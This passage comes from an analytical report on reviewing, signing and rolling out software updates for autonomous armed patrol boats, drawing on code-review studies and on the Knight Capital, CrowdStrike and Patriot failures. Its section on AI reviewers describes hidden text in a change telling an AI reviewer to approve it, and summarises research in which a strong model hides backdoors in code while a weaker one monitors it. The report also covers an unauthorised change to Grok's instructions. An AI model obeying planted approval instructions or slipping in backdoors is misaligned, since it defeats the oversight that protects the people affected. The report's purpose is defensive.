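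The human-approval rule covers only code that developers generate or modify with AI. It does not apply if an engineer edits the setting in change B by hand, even though B would change the boats' behaviour more than most AI-written edits. It probably does not cover change C either, because a retrained classifier is the product of ordinary training. The department's separate requirement to verify benchmarks before deployment would cover C. Other rules may still require human approval for both changes, but the navy would do better to apply this one to every change to a safety function, whoever wrote it.

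The rule also sets no minimum time for the review and does not bar the developer who prompted the AI from approving the result. The same instruction encourages the department to use AI to write software faster and to automate testing and delivery, so reviewers of safety functions can expect more changes waiting for review.

Some teams do reject a lot. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, told GovCIO Media (*Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*) that developers there reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. That is far from routine approval, but the figure is his own estimate, and a high rejection rate can reflect poor code as well as careful review. The figure also doesn't show how many faults remain in the 30% they accept.

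### When humans only monitor engagements

Approving updates properly matters more as people take less part in each engagement. The April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine states that AI is expected to initiate actions under human supervision and that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg News report that NDTV republished.

The doctrine describes a possible future rather than present practice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible whatever tools they use. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the new chapter favours autonomy.

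If the doctrine's prediction is right, a bad update will do more harm. An operator who has to start each engagement can make up for a poor classifier by recognising the gull on the screen and not firing. An operator who only monitors has to notice the mistake and stop it, perhaps within seconds. Suppose operators prevent 90% of mistaken engagements when they must start each one, but only 50% when they only monitor. If the same faulty classifier proposes twenty mistaken engagements a month, the boats will fire at two wrong targets when operators start each engagement and ten when they only monitor.

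The main objection is that people who approve a change in advance cannot foresee particular cases. Whoever approves change C in March cannot know that a rescue team will fly a drone over a sinking ferry in June. Engineers can test the classifier on rescue drones in general, but they cannot decide in advance whether a boat should fire near that ferry, because that depends on who is there and what is attacking.

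DoD Directive 3000.09 makes some allowance for this by requiring a weapon to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This works when the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit, such as the edge of its area, but not when the boat's classifier labels the rescue drone as an attacker with high confidence, because nothing then triggers a request for input.

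Both arguments seem right, and they support keeping both kinds of control. The approver should decide what a boat does when its classifier is uncertain, which should normally be to hold fire, and the operator should handle cases nobody listed. An update that weakens the operator's role needs stricter approval even if it doesn't change the classifier. Change B, which removes the operator during an outage, is the extreme example.

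### Whether human approval catches faults

Individual approval is worth its delays only if reviewers find faults that tests would miss. The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of software professionals by DORA, a research programme at Google. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were associated with slower processes and with larger, less frequent releases, which are harder to check and do more damage when they fail.

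The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approvals than it looks. DORA's performance measure gives higher scores for fast, frequent releases, so an organisation that waits for a board will score worse partly by definition. Some organisations also add approvals because their software keeps failing. The finding on failed changes is more useful, although it too relies on respondents' reports about their own organisations.

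DORA still recommended human review of every change, by a colleague on the same team, together with automated tests. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings and adds that teams should flag risky changes for extra scrutiny. But in 2019 a reviewer could usually assume that a colleague had written the code and could explain it. AI tools have since weakened that assumption and increased the amount of code to review.

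*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company through this shift, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues can examine before they are added to the main code. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

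| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from a similar starting point, the number of changes that went ahead without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

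Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may never have caught much, the AI reviewers may have found the faults that people used to find, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, and they warn that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The review figures also come from a before-and-after comparison at one company that was unusually keen on AI.

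The result does not carry over easily to an armed boat. A software company can reverse a bad change within minutes of noticing it. Some of the worst faults in the navy's updates would remain hidden until a boat met a rare situation, so a flat reversal rate before then would be weak evidence that the updates were safe.

Other studies find the same pressure on reviewers. Of the 239 respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who contributed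 the changes, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. For contributors classed as fleet operators, who presumably run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI does not fully explain the low rate.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a human and an AI had produced together closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, whose knowledge of the code might have made lighter review harmless.

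Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, show that people can still miss errors when they review each case. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

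Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI worked through written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those with error-free advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested some 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew a little about AI were more likely to over-rely on it than those who knew nothing or a great deal. A half-day introduction for the navy's reviewers might therefore do more harm than good.

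None of these experiments involved approving updates, and doctors shown a wrong diagnosis face a different task from engineers reading code. But the results give good reason to doubt that a person who signs off on an AI's recommendation has judged it independently. None of the studies measures how often a reviewer catches a serious fault in a safety function, which is what the navy would most like to know.

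### Thirty changes and forty hours

The navy can still compare ways of using its 40 hours if it makes some assumptions. Suppose six of the thirty weekly changes touch the gun, the classifier or the no-fire zone, and each has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that the automated tests miss. Each of the other 24 has a 1% chance. Over 100 weeks, the office would receive 60 serious faults in the risky changes and 24 in the rest.

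Suppose also that a full three-hour review catches 80% of serious faults. If the reviewers spread their time evenly, each change gets 80 minutes, and they catch 40%. If they give the six risky changes full reviews, they use 18 hours and have 55 minutes for each of the others, enough to catch 30% of the serious faults in those.

| Plan | Hours a week | Faults caught in 100 weeks | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
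| Hurried review of all thirty | 40 | 34 | 50 |
| Full review of the six riskiest, tests only for the rest | 18 | 48 | 36 |
| Full review of the six riskiest, 55 minutes for each of the rest | 40 | 55 | 29 |
| Full review of all thirty | 90 | 67 | 17 |

Fully reviewing only the six riskiest changes catches more faults than hurriedly reviewing everything, and takes less than half the time. The reviewers could spend the remaining 22 hours looking briefly at the other changes, as in the third plan. It might be better to pick seven of those changes at random each week and review them fully, which takes 21 hours. This would catch one or two fewer faults over the 100 weeks than the brief looks would, but it would help the office learn whether the changes it considered safe really are.

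The comparison depends on whether someone can identify the risky changes. If the 84 faults were spread evenly over all thirty changes, the six full reviews would catch only about 13 of them, while hurried review of everything would catch 34. Full review of the six alone catches more only if they contain more than half the serious faults. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor after someone sent a small update to the wrong memory address, which shows that sorting changes by how important they look is risky.

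The choice also depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. If they find most faults in the first half-hour, spreading their time across more changes makes more sense. If they need an hour to understand a change, an 80-minute review leaves only 20 minutes to look for faults. The navy could measure this by giving its reviewers old changes with known faults and different amounts of time.

### Why a low error rate needs about 3,000 runs

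Automated tests relieve the reviewers, but showing that a serious error is rare takes many runs. The 3,000 or so gulls needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 come from a short calculation. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the classifier would get any one gull right with probability 0.999. The chance of getting *n* gulls right in a row would be 0.999^*n*:

| Gulls tested without a mistake | Chance of this if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
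|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A classifier with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would therefore have at most about a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 gulls without a mistake, which is what 95% confidence means here. The exact number is the solution to 0.999^*n* = 0.05, which is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or just under 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed is three divided by the error rate, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. For the 1 in 1,000 limit, the navy needs about 4,700 runs in total if the classifier makes one mistake, and about 6,300 if it makes two.

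The test runs have to be independent and resemble what the boats will meet. Three thousand video frames of the same gull are closer to one run than to 3,000, and runs with gulls in bright sunshine are weak evidence of how the software will handle gulls at dusk. Collecting evidence from patrols is slower than using a test library. To show that a particular failure happens on fewer than one patrol in 1,000, the fleet would need to go 15 weeks without that failure, and the engineers could not change the software during that time.

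An automatic process can undermine the test by making too many attempts. Suppose software retrains the classifier every night and loads the first version that passes. A version with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If every night's version is that bad and is tested on a fresh set of gulls, the chance that at least one passes within fourteen nights is 51% (1 − 0.95^14). If the same gulls are reused, engineers or software can gradually tune the model to them. A pre-approved range should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the test recordings should be kept out of training and replaced regularly.

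This calculation suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on change C examining the tests. Inspecting a retrained classifier's file for three hours would add almost nothing, but a reviewer can check whether the tests include rescue aircraft, dusk and the new patrol area.

### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

The most effective remedy for rubber-stamping is to send people fewer decisions. An office that moves its routine edits into a pre-approved range can give the rest proper attention. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan development, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. The programme office should also set a weekly limit on reviews. Once it reaches the limit, further changes should wait, even if the boats' commander is impatient, because otherwise reviewers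 will keep up by reading faster. Changes that can't wait should go through an emergency procedure rather than a rushed review.

Reviewers should also form a view before they see the machine's, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who saw the suggestion while they were deciding. The navy could ask a reviewer to write down what a change will do to the boats, and what could go wrong, before opening the test results or any AI assessment. This takes about ten minutes and exposes a reviewer who has not understood the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes audits of understanding for AI research. The navy could run a modest version by picking an approved change each month and asking its approver to explain it to an engineer from another programme.

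The programme office could measure how well the reviewers are doing by slipping a few changes with known faults into the queue and counting how many they stop. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the reviewers stop twelve out of twenty, their catch rate is probably somewhere between 36% and 81%, which is still much better than a guess. Someone has to make sure the planted changes can never reach a boat.

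The refusal rate is easier to collect, and it can be a sign of whether reviewers are still reading the changes. A reviewer who has approved 300 changes in a row may have been sent good work by excellent engineers, or may have stopped reading. The office should look into a run like that but should not set a target for refusals, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting harmless changes.

### Whether AI may review changes written by AI

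Many software teams already let AI do some of the reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then handled, and between 13% and 23% let it comment by itself. Interviews suggested that developers turned to these tools because the volume of changes was growing.

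An AI reviewer can read all 30 of the navy's changes every night without getting tired, including the 24 that people barely have time for. It can also compare a change with every earlier one, which might reveal that a two-second wait had gradually become two minutes.

An AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the change. Suppose an AI tool leaves a serious fault in 5% of its changes, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of them. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the causes of the writer's mistakes, 1% of changes still contain a fault. But if both come from the same model and share a blind spot that covers half the faults, the reviewer catches none of that half and 80% of the rest, so 3% of changes are still faulty. The review record looks equally reassuring in both cases. A reviewer from a different maker should help, though models that learned from similar data may still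 share blind spots.

A deliberate attack is harder to handle. Someone could hide text in a change that instructs the AI reviewer to approve it, or the model writing the change could try to get harmful code through. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the second problem in the 2023 paper *AI Control*. They had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in programming solutions, used the weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 to rate how suspicious each solution looked, and had experts check a small number of those rated most suspicious. This worked better than relying on the weaker model alone. The models are now old, but the division of work suits an office with 40 hours of review time, because the AI's ratings could help it choose which changes get the full three hours.

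An AI reviewer should be allowed to stop a change or send it to a person, because a mistaken objection only causes a delay. Its approval can be enough for changes that are inside a pre-approved range and that the crew can easily reverse. The AI's approval should not replace human approval of a safety function, and Instruction 8430.01 does not allow it to when AI wrote the change. The instruction also requires a record of the models that teams use to generate or test software. The approver should check that record to see whether the same model wrote and tested the change.

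How the AI presents its findings matters too. A message that it found no problems encourages the person to agree, while a comment on a particular line gives them something to examine. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described going to the line in question and reaching their own conclusion. For the gun lock, the AI reviewer could list the three lines most likely to be wrong, even when it considers all of them correct.

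## Making sure that only the approved change is loaded

Even if the programme office reviews change C carefully, the wrong file can still be loaded at the pier. Somebody has to copy the classifier onto forty boats, and a crew might use last month's file, a damaged copy or one that an intruder has altered. The approval offers no protection unless the boat rejects such a file, and it has no effect on a boat that everyone forgot to update.

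### From the approved file to the running boat

Five steps connect an approval with the software that a boat actually runs:

1. The programme office computes a hash of the approved file. A hash is a fingerprint that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. With the common SHA-256 formula it is 64 characters long, however large the file. Changing one digit of a no-fire zone produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The approval should quote the hash, because two different files can both have the name "classifier 7".
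2. The approver signs a short statement containing the hash, the file's size and a version number. A digital signature requires a private key, which the approver keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.
3. The boat checks the signature against a public key that its builder stored aboard, then computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two. Uptane, an open standard for updating the computers in road vehicles, adds checks that the file suits the hardware, has the stated length and is no older than the version already installed. If a check fails, the computer skips the installation and reports the failure.
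4. The boat reports what it now carries. Under Uptane, each report contains the name, length and hashes of the installed file, and the computer signs it with a key of its own. The report also includes a number that changes with every update cycle, so an attacker cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The navy keeps a record of the hash that each boat should carry and the approval that allows it. Software ashore compares the boats' reports with this record before each patrol. If a boat doesn't match, its gun stays locked.

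The signature must cover the settings and maps as well as the programs. If the lost-link setting is in an unsigned text file, a technician with a laptop can make change B in ten seconds, and every signature on the boat will still be valid. The patrol area and its no-fire zone should also be in the same signed package, so that nobody can load one without the other.

The report in the fourth step does not prove which software is running. A crew may install a new classifier without restarting the computer, which keeps running the old one from memory. An intruder who controls the boat's software can also make it send a false report. A separate security chip helps with both problems. It records the hash of each program as the program starts, and signs the list with a key that the boat's main software cannot read. This process, called attestation, provides good evidence of what started, but an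 intruder may still alter a program in memory afterwards.

None of these steps tests whether the update is safe or works correctly. Uptane explicitly excludes malware already inside a trusted package from its scope, and a classifier that mistakes gulls for targets will pass every check if the navy has approved it.

### The server that Knight Capital missed

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its eight order-routing servers. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

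The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. Knight had started installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer received that signal.

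In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

A signature check alone might not have stopped this, because the code on the eighth server was Knight's own and would have carried a valid signature from years earlier. Checking the code on all eight servers against a list of expected hashes would have exposed the mismatch before trading began. The SEC thought that even a simple check by a second person could have averted the loss.

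The case also shows that a partly updated fleet can be more dangerous than one that is entirely out of date. The flag was harmless as long as every server gave it the same meaning. Suppose the shore station sends the boats numbered commands, and command 7 means "resume searching" in the new software but "unlock the gun" in the old. A boat that missed the update would unlock its gun when the station meant it to resume searching. Engineers should give new functions new numbers, and the shore station should confirm a boat's version before sending it any command whose meaning has changed.

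Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that problem but did not examine more broadly how its systems might send mistaken orders. After the 2012 loss, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first case under a rule on brokers' access to the markets. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it limited its trading and how it responded to incidents.

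### Dividing the power to sign

If one key can authorise an update, whoever steals it can update the whole fleet. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two incidents in August 2008 that came close to this. An intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Staff typed the key's passphrase on that server, where the intruder might have recorded it. At Red Hat, which also distributes Linux, special hardware apparently kept the key safe, but an intruder still managed to have malicious software signed with it. A computer that receives such software can't distinguish it from software signed with a stolen key.

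Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework to limit the damage from such break-ins. It divides the power to sign among four roles. The last column lists what each role could do for the patrol boats.

| Role | What its signature vouches for | How to keep the key | Use on the boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the other roles may use | Offline, with several holders | Replacing a stolen key |
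| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | With several holders | Approving a classifier |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists of approved files belong together | One key is usually enough | Stopping an intruder from combining a new patrol area with an old no-fire zone |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | Online, because software signs often | Revealing that someone is withholding updates |

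The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be on a connected computer. A thief with only that key can keep boats on an old version for a while, but cannot make them install a false one. In the original design, a thief can install a false file only with the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together, or with enough of the root keys to replace the others. An organisation that keeps its snapshot and timestamp keys on the same server therefore depends almost entirely on its targets keys.

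A role can also delegate part of its power. The programme office could let the theatre commander sign patrol areas but not classifiers, which would enforce much of the division of authority that suits routine changes. Delegation controls which files the commander may sign but not their contents, so the boat still needs ordinary software that rejects a patrol area outside the tested waters, whoever signed it.

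Uptane adapts this design to vehicles by using two repositories of signed information. People control the image repository, which holds the approved files and changes fairly rarely. The director repository is mostly automated, and decides which files each vehicle should install by looking the vehicle up in an inventory database. The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if its descriptions in both repositories match. An intruder who took over the director could therefore send a boat the wrong approved classifier, but not an unapproved one.

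Smaller computers in the vehicle may check only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the other checks. This is reasonable for a computer that controls a window motor, but one that controls a gun should do the full check itself.

### Any two of three keys

A role can also require several signatures. In a "two of three" arrangement, three people hold one key each and any two of them can approve an update. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, each holder is reachable 90% of the time, and these events are independent.

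Thieves can misuse the arrangement if they obtain all three keys or exactly two, which can happen in three ways. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The navy can approve an update when at least two holders are reachable, which has a probability of 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can approve an update | Chance that the navy can approve one |
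|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 90% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 81% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 99.1% |

Requiring two of three keys makes misuse about three times as likely as requiring two of two, but the chance is still very small, and the navy is without enough keys only 2.8% of the time instead of 19%. Three of five looks better on both counts, but it is hard to find five people who will each look after a key properly. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store several together, where they are no safer than a single key.

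They also doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the risk of theft. The table is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how often one will fail, and even the comparison depends on the keys failing independently. If each key still has a 1% chance of theft, but one theft in ten takes all three keys because they are in the same safe, the chance of misuse rises to about 0.12%, four times the figure in the table. Keys can also fail together if they were made with the same faulty software, as can key holders if they all trust the same forged e-mail or report to an admiral who tells them to sign.

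Three holders on one base may also all be out of reach during a power cut or a public holiday, which are likely times for an attack. The navy should give the holders different locations, superiors and equipment.

A two-of-three rule also treats the key holders as interchangeable, which is wrong for change C. If the programme manager, the chief engineer and the independent tester each held a key, the first two could leave the tester out. The navy can instead require signatures from any two of three people in the programme office and from either of two testers. With the same assumptions, the navy could approve an update 96.2% of the time, and thieves would have about a 0.0006% chance of stealing enough keys to approve one. The contract determines whether the maker holds a key.

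A second signature doesn't prove that a second person looked. US rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the two-person rule in the Pentagon's safety manuals, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. Air Force Manual 91-119, which covers the software in these weapons, applies the same principle to critical code. A general Pentagon handbook on software safety calls for at least two people who thoroughly know the design, code, testing and operation of each module.

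Those rules would be far too much work for a new patrol area, but the navy could adopt part of them for B and C. Each signer should compute the hash from a separately obtained copy of the file and compare it with the hash in the test report. On the pier, the second crew member should know what a correct installation looks like, because someone who is there only to meet the two-person requirement will not notice the wrong file.

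### Changed instructions at xAI

Such rules work only if the software enforces them. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok receives before each conversation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

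xAI already required a review of such changes, but whoever made this one got round it. The company did not name the person or explain how. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. As far as anyone has reported, the incident cost the company embarrassment rather than money.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. Whatever xAI did after that incident, it was still possible to bypass the review three months later.

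The extra checks matter most, provided they are technical. If Grok's servers rejected any instructions without two valid signatures, an employee with access to the file could edit it but could not deploy the edit. Monitoring is a useful second defence, but it works only after the public has seen the bad answers.

Publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub lets outsiders criticise a change, but they cannot tell whether Grok is running the published text. To check, they would need a signed report from the servers containing the hash of the instructions in use. Asking Grok is not enough. It told one user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a language model can produce a statement like that without any evidence for it.

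### Two boats first

Once the right file is ready and the boats are set to reject any other, the navy still has to decide how many boats to update on the first day. In a staged release, crews load the update on a few boats and continue only if those behave as expected.

Suppose the new classifier has a fault that appears in 5% of patrols. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* patrols is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is about 40% after 10 patrols and 95% after 60. Each boat makes five patrols a week, so the navy might proceed like this:

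| Time | Boats updated | Patrols so far | Chance that a 5% fault has appeared | Chance that a 1% fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 1 | 2 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| End of week 2 | 10 | 60 | 95% | 45% |
| End of week 3 | 40 | 260 | Almost 100% | 93% |

A clean first week is therefore weak evidence. Updating only two boats at first mainly limits the damage from an obvious fault. If the navy needs two days to notice a fault and react, a fully updated fleet will make about 57 patrols in that time, while two updated boats will make about three.

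The table gives the chance that a fault appears, which is higher than the chance that somebody recognises it. If reviewers of the recordings notice the fault only half the times it appears, the chance of catching a 5% fault within 60 patrols falls from 95% to 78%. The first boats should also work in varied waters, including some with gulls.

A safer way to collect evidence would be to run the new classifier alongside the old one on all forty boats, with only the old one connected to the gun. The engineers would get 200 patrols' worth of comparisons each week, and could study every object that the two versions labelled differently. This also works for change B, because a boat that has lost its link could hold fire as it does now and record what it would have shot at. The records would not show what would have happened in a real engagement after the first shot, so the navy would still need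 a staged release afterwards.

Staging has a drawback too, because while two boats try out change C, the other thirty-eight still miss the new drone. Some threats must be dealt with in less than three weeks, and those need an emergency procedure.

### A configuration file that skipped the stages

When CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused one of the largest computer failures in history, it was using staged releases for its code but not for its configuration files.

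According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its Falcon software first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike had a faster process for files that Falcon used to detect new kinds of attack. Software checked each file, and the company then sent it out without staging the release or letting customers delay it.

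On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than 8 million Windows systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at about $500 million.

The fault dated from February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of file had 21 fields, while the Falcon code supplied values for only 20 of them. During testing, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The first four files released in this format also caused no trouble. One of the July files contained a real condition in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The checking program had passed the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

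Hashes and signatures would not have helped, because every machine received the file that CrowdStrike meant to send. A staged release would have helped a great deal, because the crashes came quickly and were obvious. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines, it might have crashed about 80,000 instead of 8 million.

CrowdStrike correctly said that the file was configuration data, not code, but that was a poor reason to skip the stages, and it would be a poor reason for change B too.

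By 27 July CrowdStrike had added a check that the number of fields matches, and another that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. Its tests now put a real condition in every field. It also began releasing these files in stages, with a waiting period between them, and let customers choose when and where to install them. Two outside firms were reviewing the code. Staging is the most valuable of these changes because it also limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for.

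### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier approved version. It is the usual response to a bad update, but it can fail in ways that are hard to foresee during an emergency.

While Knight's losses were mounting, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left the old code running on all eight. Flagged orders were still arriving, so those seven servers started Power Peg too. The old code had been safe only as long as nobody sent it flagged orders. The navy should therefore record which parts belong together and restore them all at once. If crews restore the old classifier, they must also restore the score threshold that the programme office approved for it and any shore software that depends on it.

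CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had kept crashing and restarting and could not download the correction. People had to repair them by hand, and it took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows machines back online. A boat should keep its previous version in separate storage and return to it automatically if the new one fails to start. Uptane recommends making such a backup before installation. The gun should stay locked until someone ashore has confirmed which version the boat is running.

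Rollback also conflicts with the security rule against installing old versions. An old version may contain a flaw that engineers have since fixed, and an attacker could try to reinstall it because its signature is still genuine. Uptane prevents this with a release counter that increases with each version, and a vehicle rejects any file whose counter is lower than the last one. But the same check would stop the navy from restoring a good classifier after a bad update. The solution is to release the old classifier again under a higher number, with new signatures. The key holders have to decide whether the old flaw matters more than the new fault, and they need to be reachable when the fault appears.

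The navy can make much of this decision in advance. When it approves change C, it can also approve the version to roll back to and prepare the signed package that would restore that version. A crew should then practise the rollback on one boat before the other thirty-nine receive the update. The navy would learn how long a rollback takes and whether the restored boat passes its checks, and the fleet would lose perhaps one patrol.

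## Handling changes that cannot wait

Reviews, signatures and staged releases take time, and meanwhile the boats sail with the old software. The navy can usually accept that. But if a fault in the old software is causing the loss of boats or lives, every day of checking risks more losses, and the approver has to decide how much checking to skip.

### The correction that reached Dhahran a day late

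On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 other people. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to a small error in how Patriot measured time.

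Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each tick, and the error grew for as long as the system stayed on.

The radar used the prediction to decide where to look. Once it had detected a possible Scud, it searched only a limited area, the range gate, and ignored everything outside. A Scud moves so fast that even a small timing error put the gate in the wrong place:

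| Hours since the last restart | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The army had paid little attention to long runs because it expected crews to move a Patriot every few hours. American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders, which they feared might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data showed the US Army that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February because wartime transport took so long to arrange. Analysing the fault and preparing the correction took five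 of the fifteen days and delivery took ten, so faster delivery could have saved more time than faster approval.

The army could also have protected the barracks better without new software. Restarting Patriot set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and put the battery out of action for less than five minutes in total.

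On 21 February the Patriot office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a correction was coming, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials could have worked out a limit of about 20 hours, because they knew that the gate shifted by 20% in eight hours and that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. They assumed, however, that nobody ran a battery for that long. Judging by how long it had been running, the battery at Dhahran had last restarted at about the time they sent the warning. After another restart it could have tracked the Scud, though it might still have missed.

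### Sending the A320 back to an earlier version

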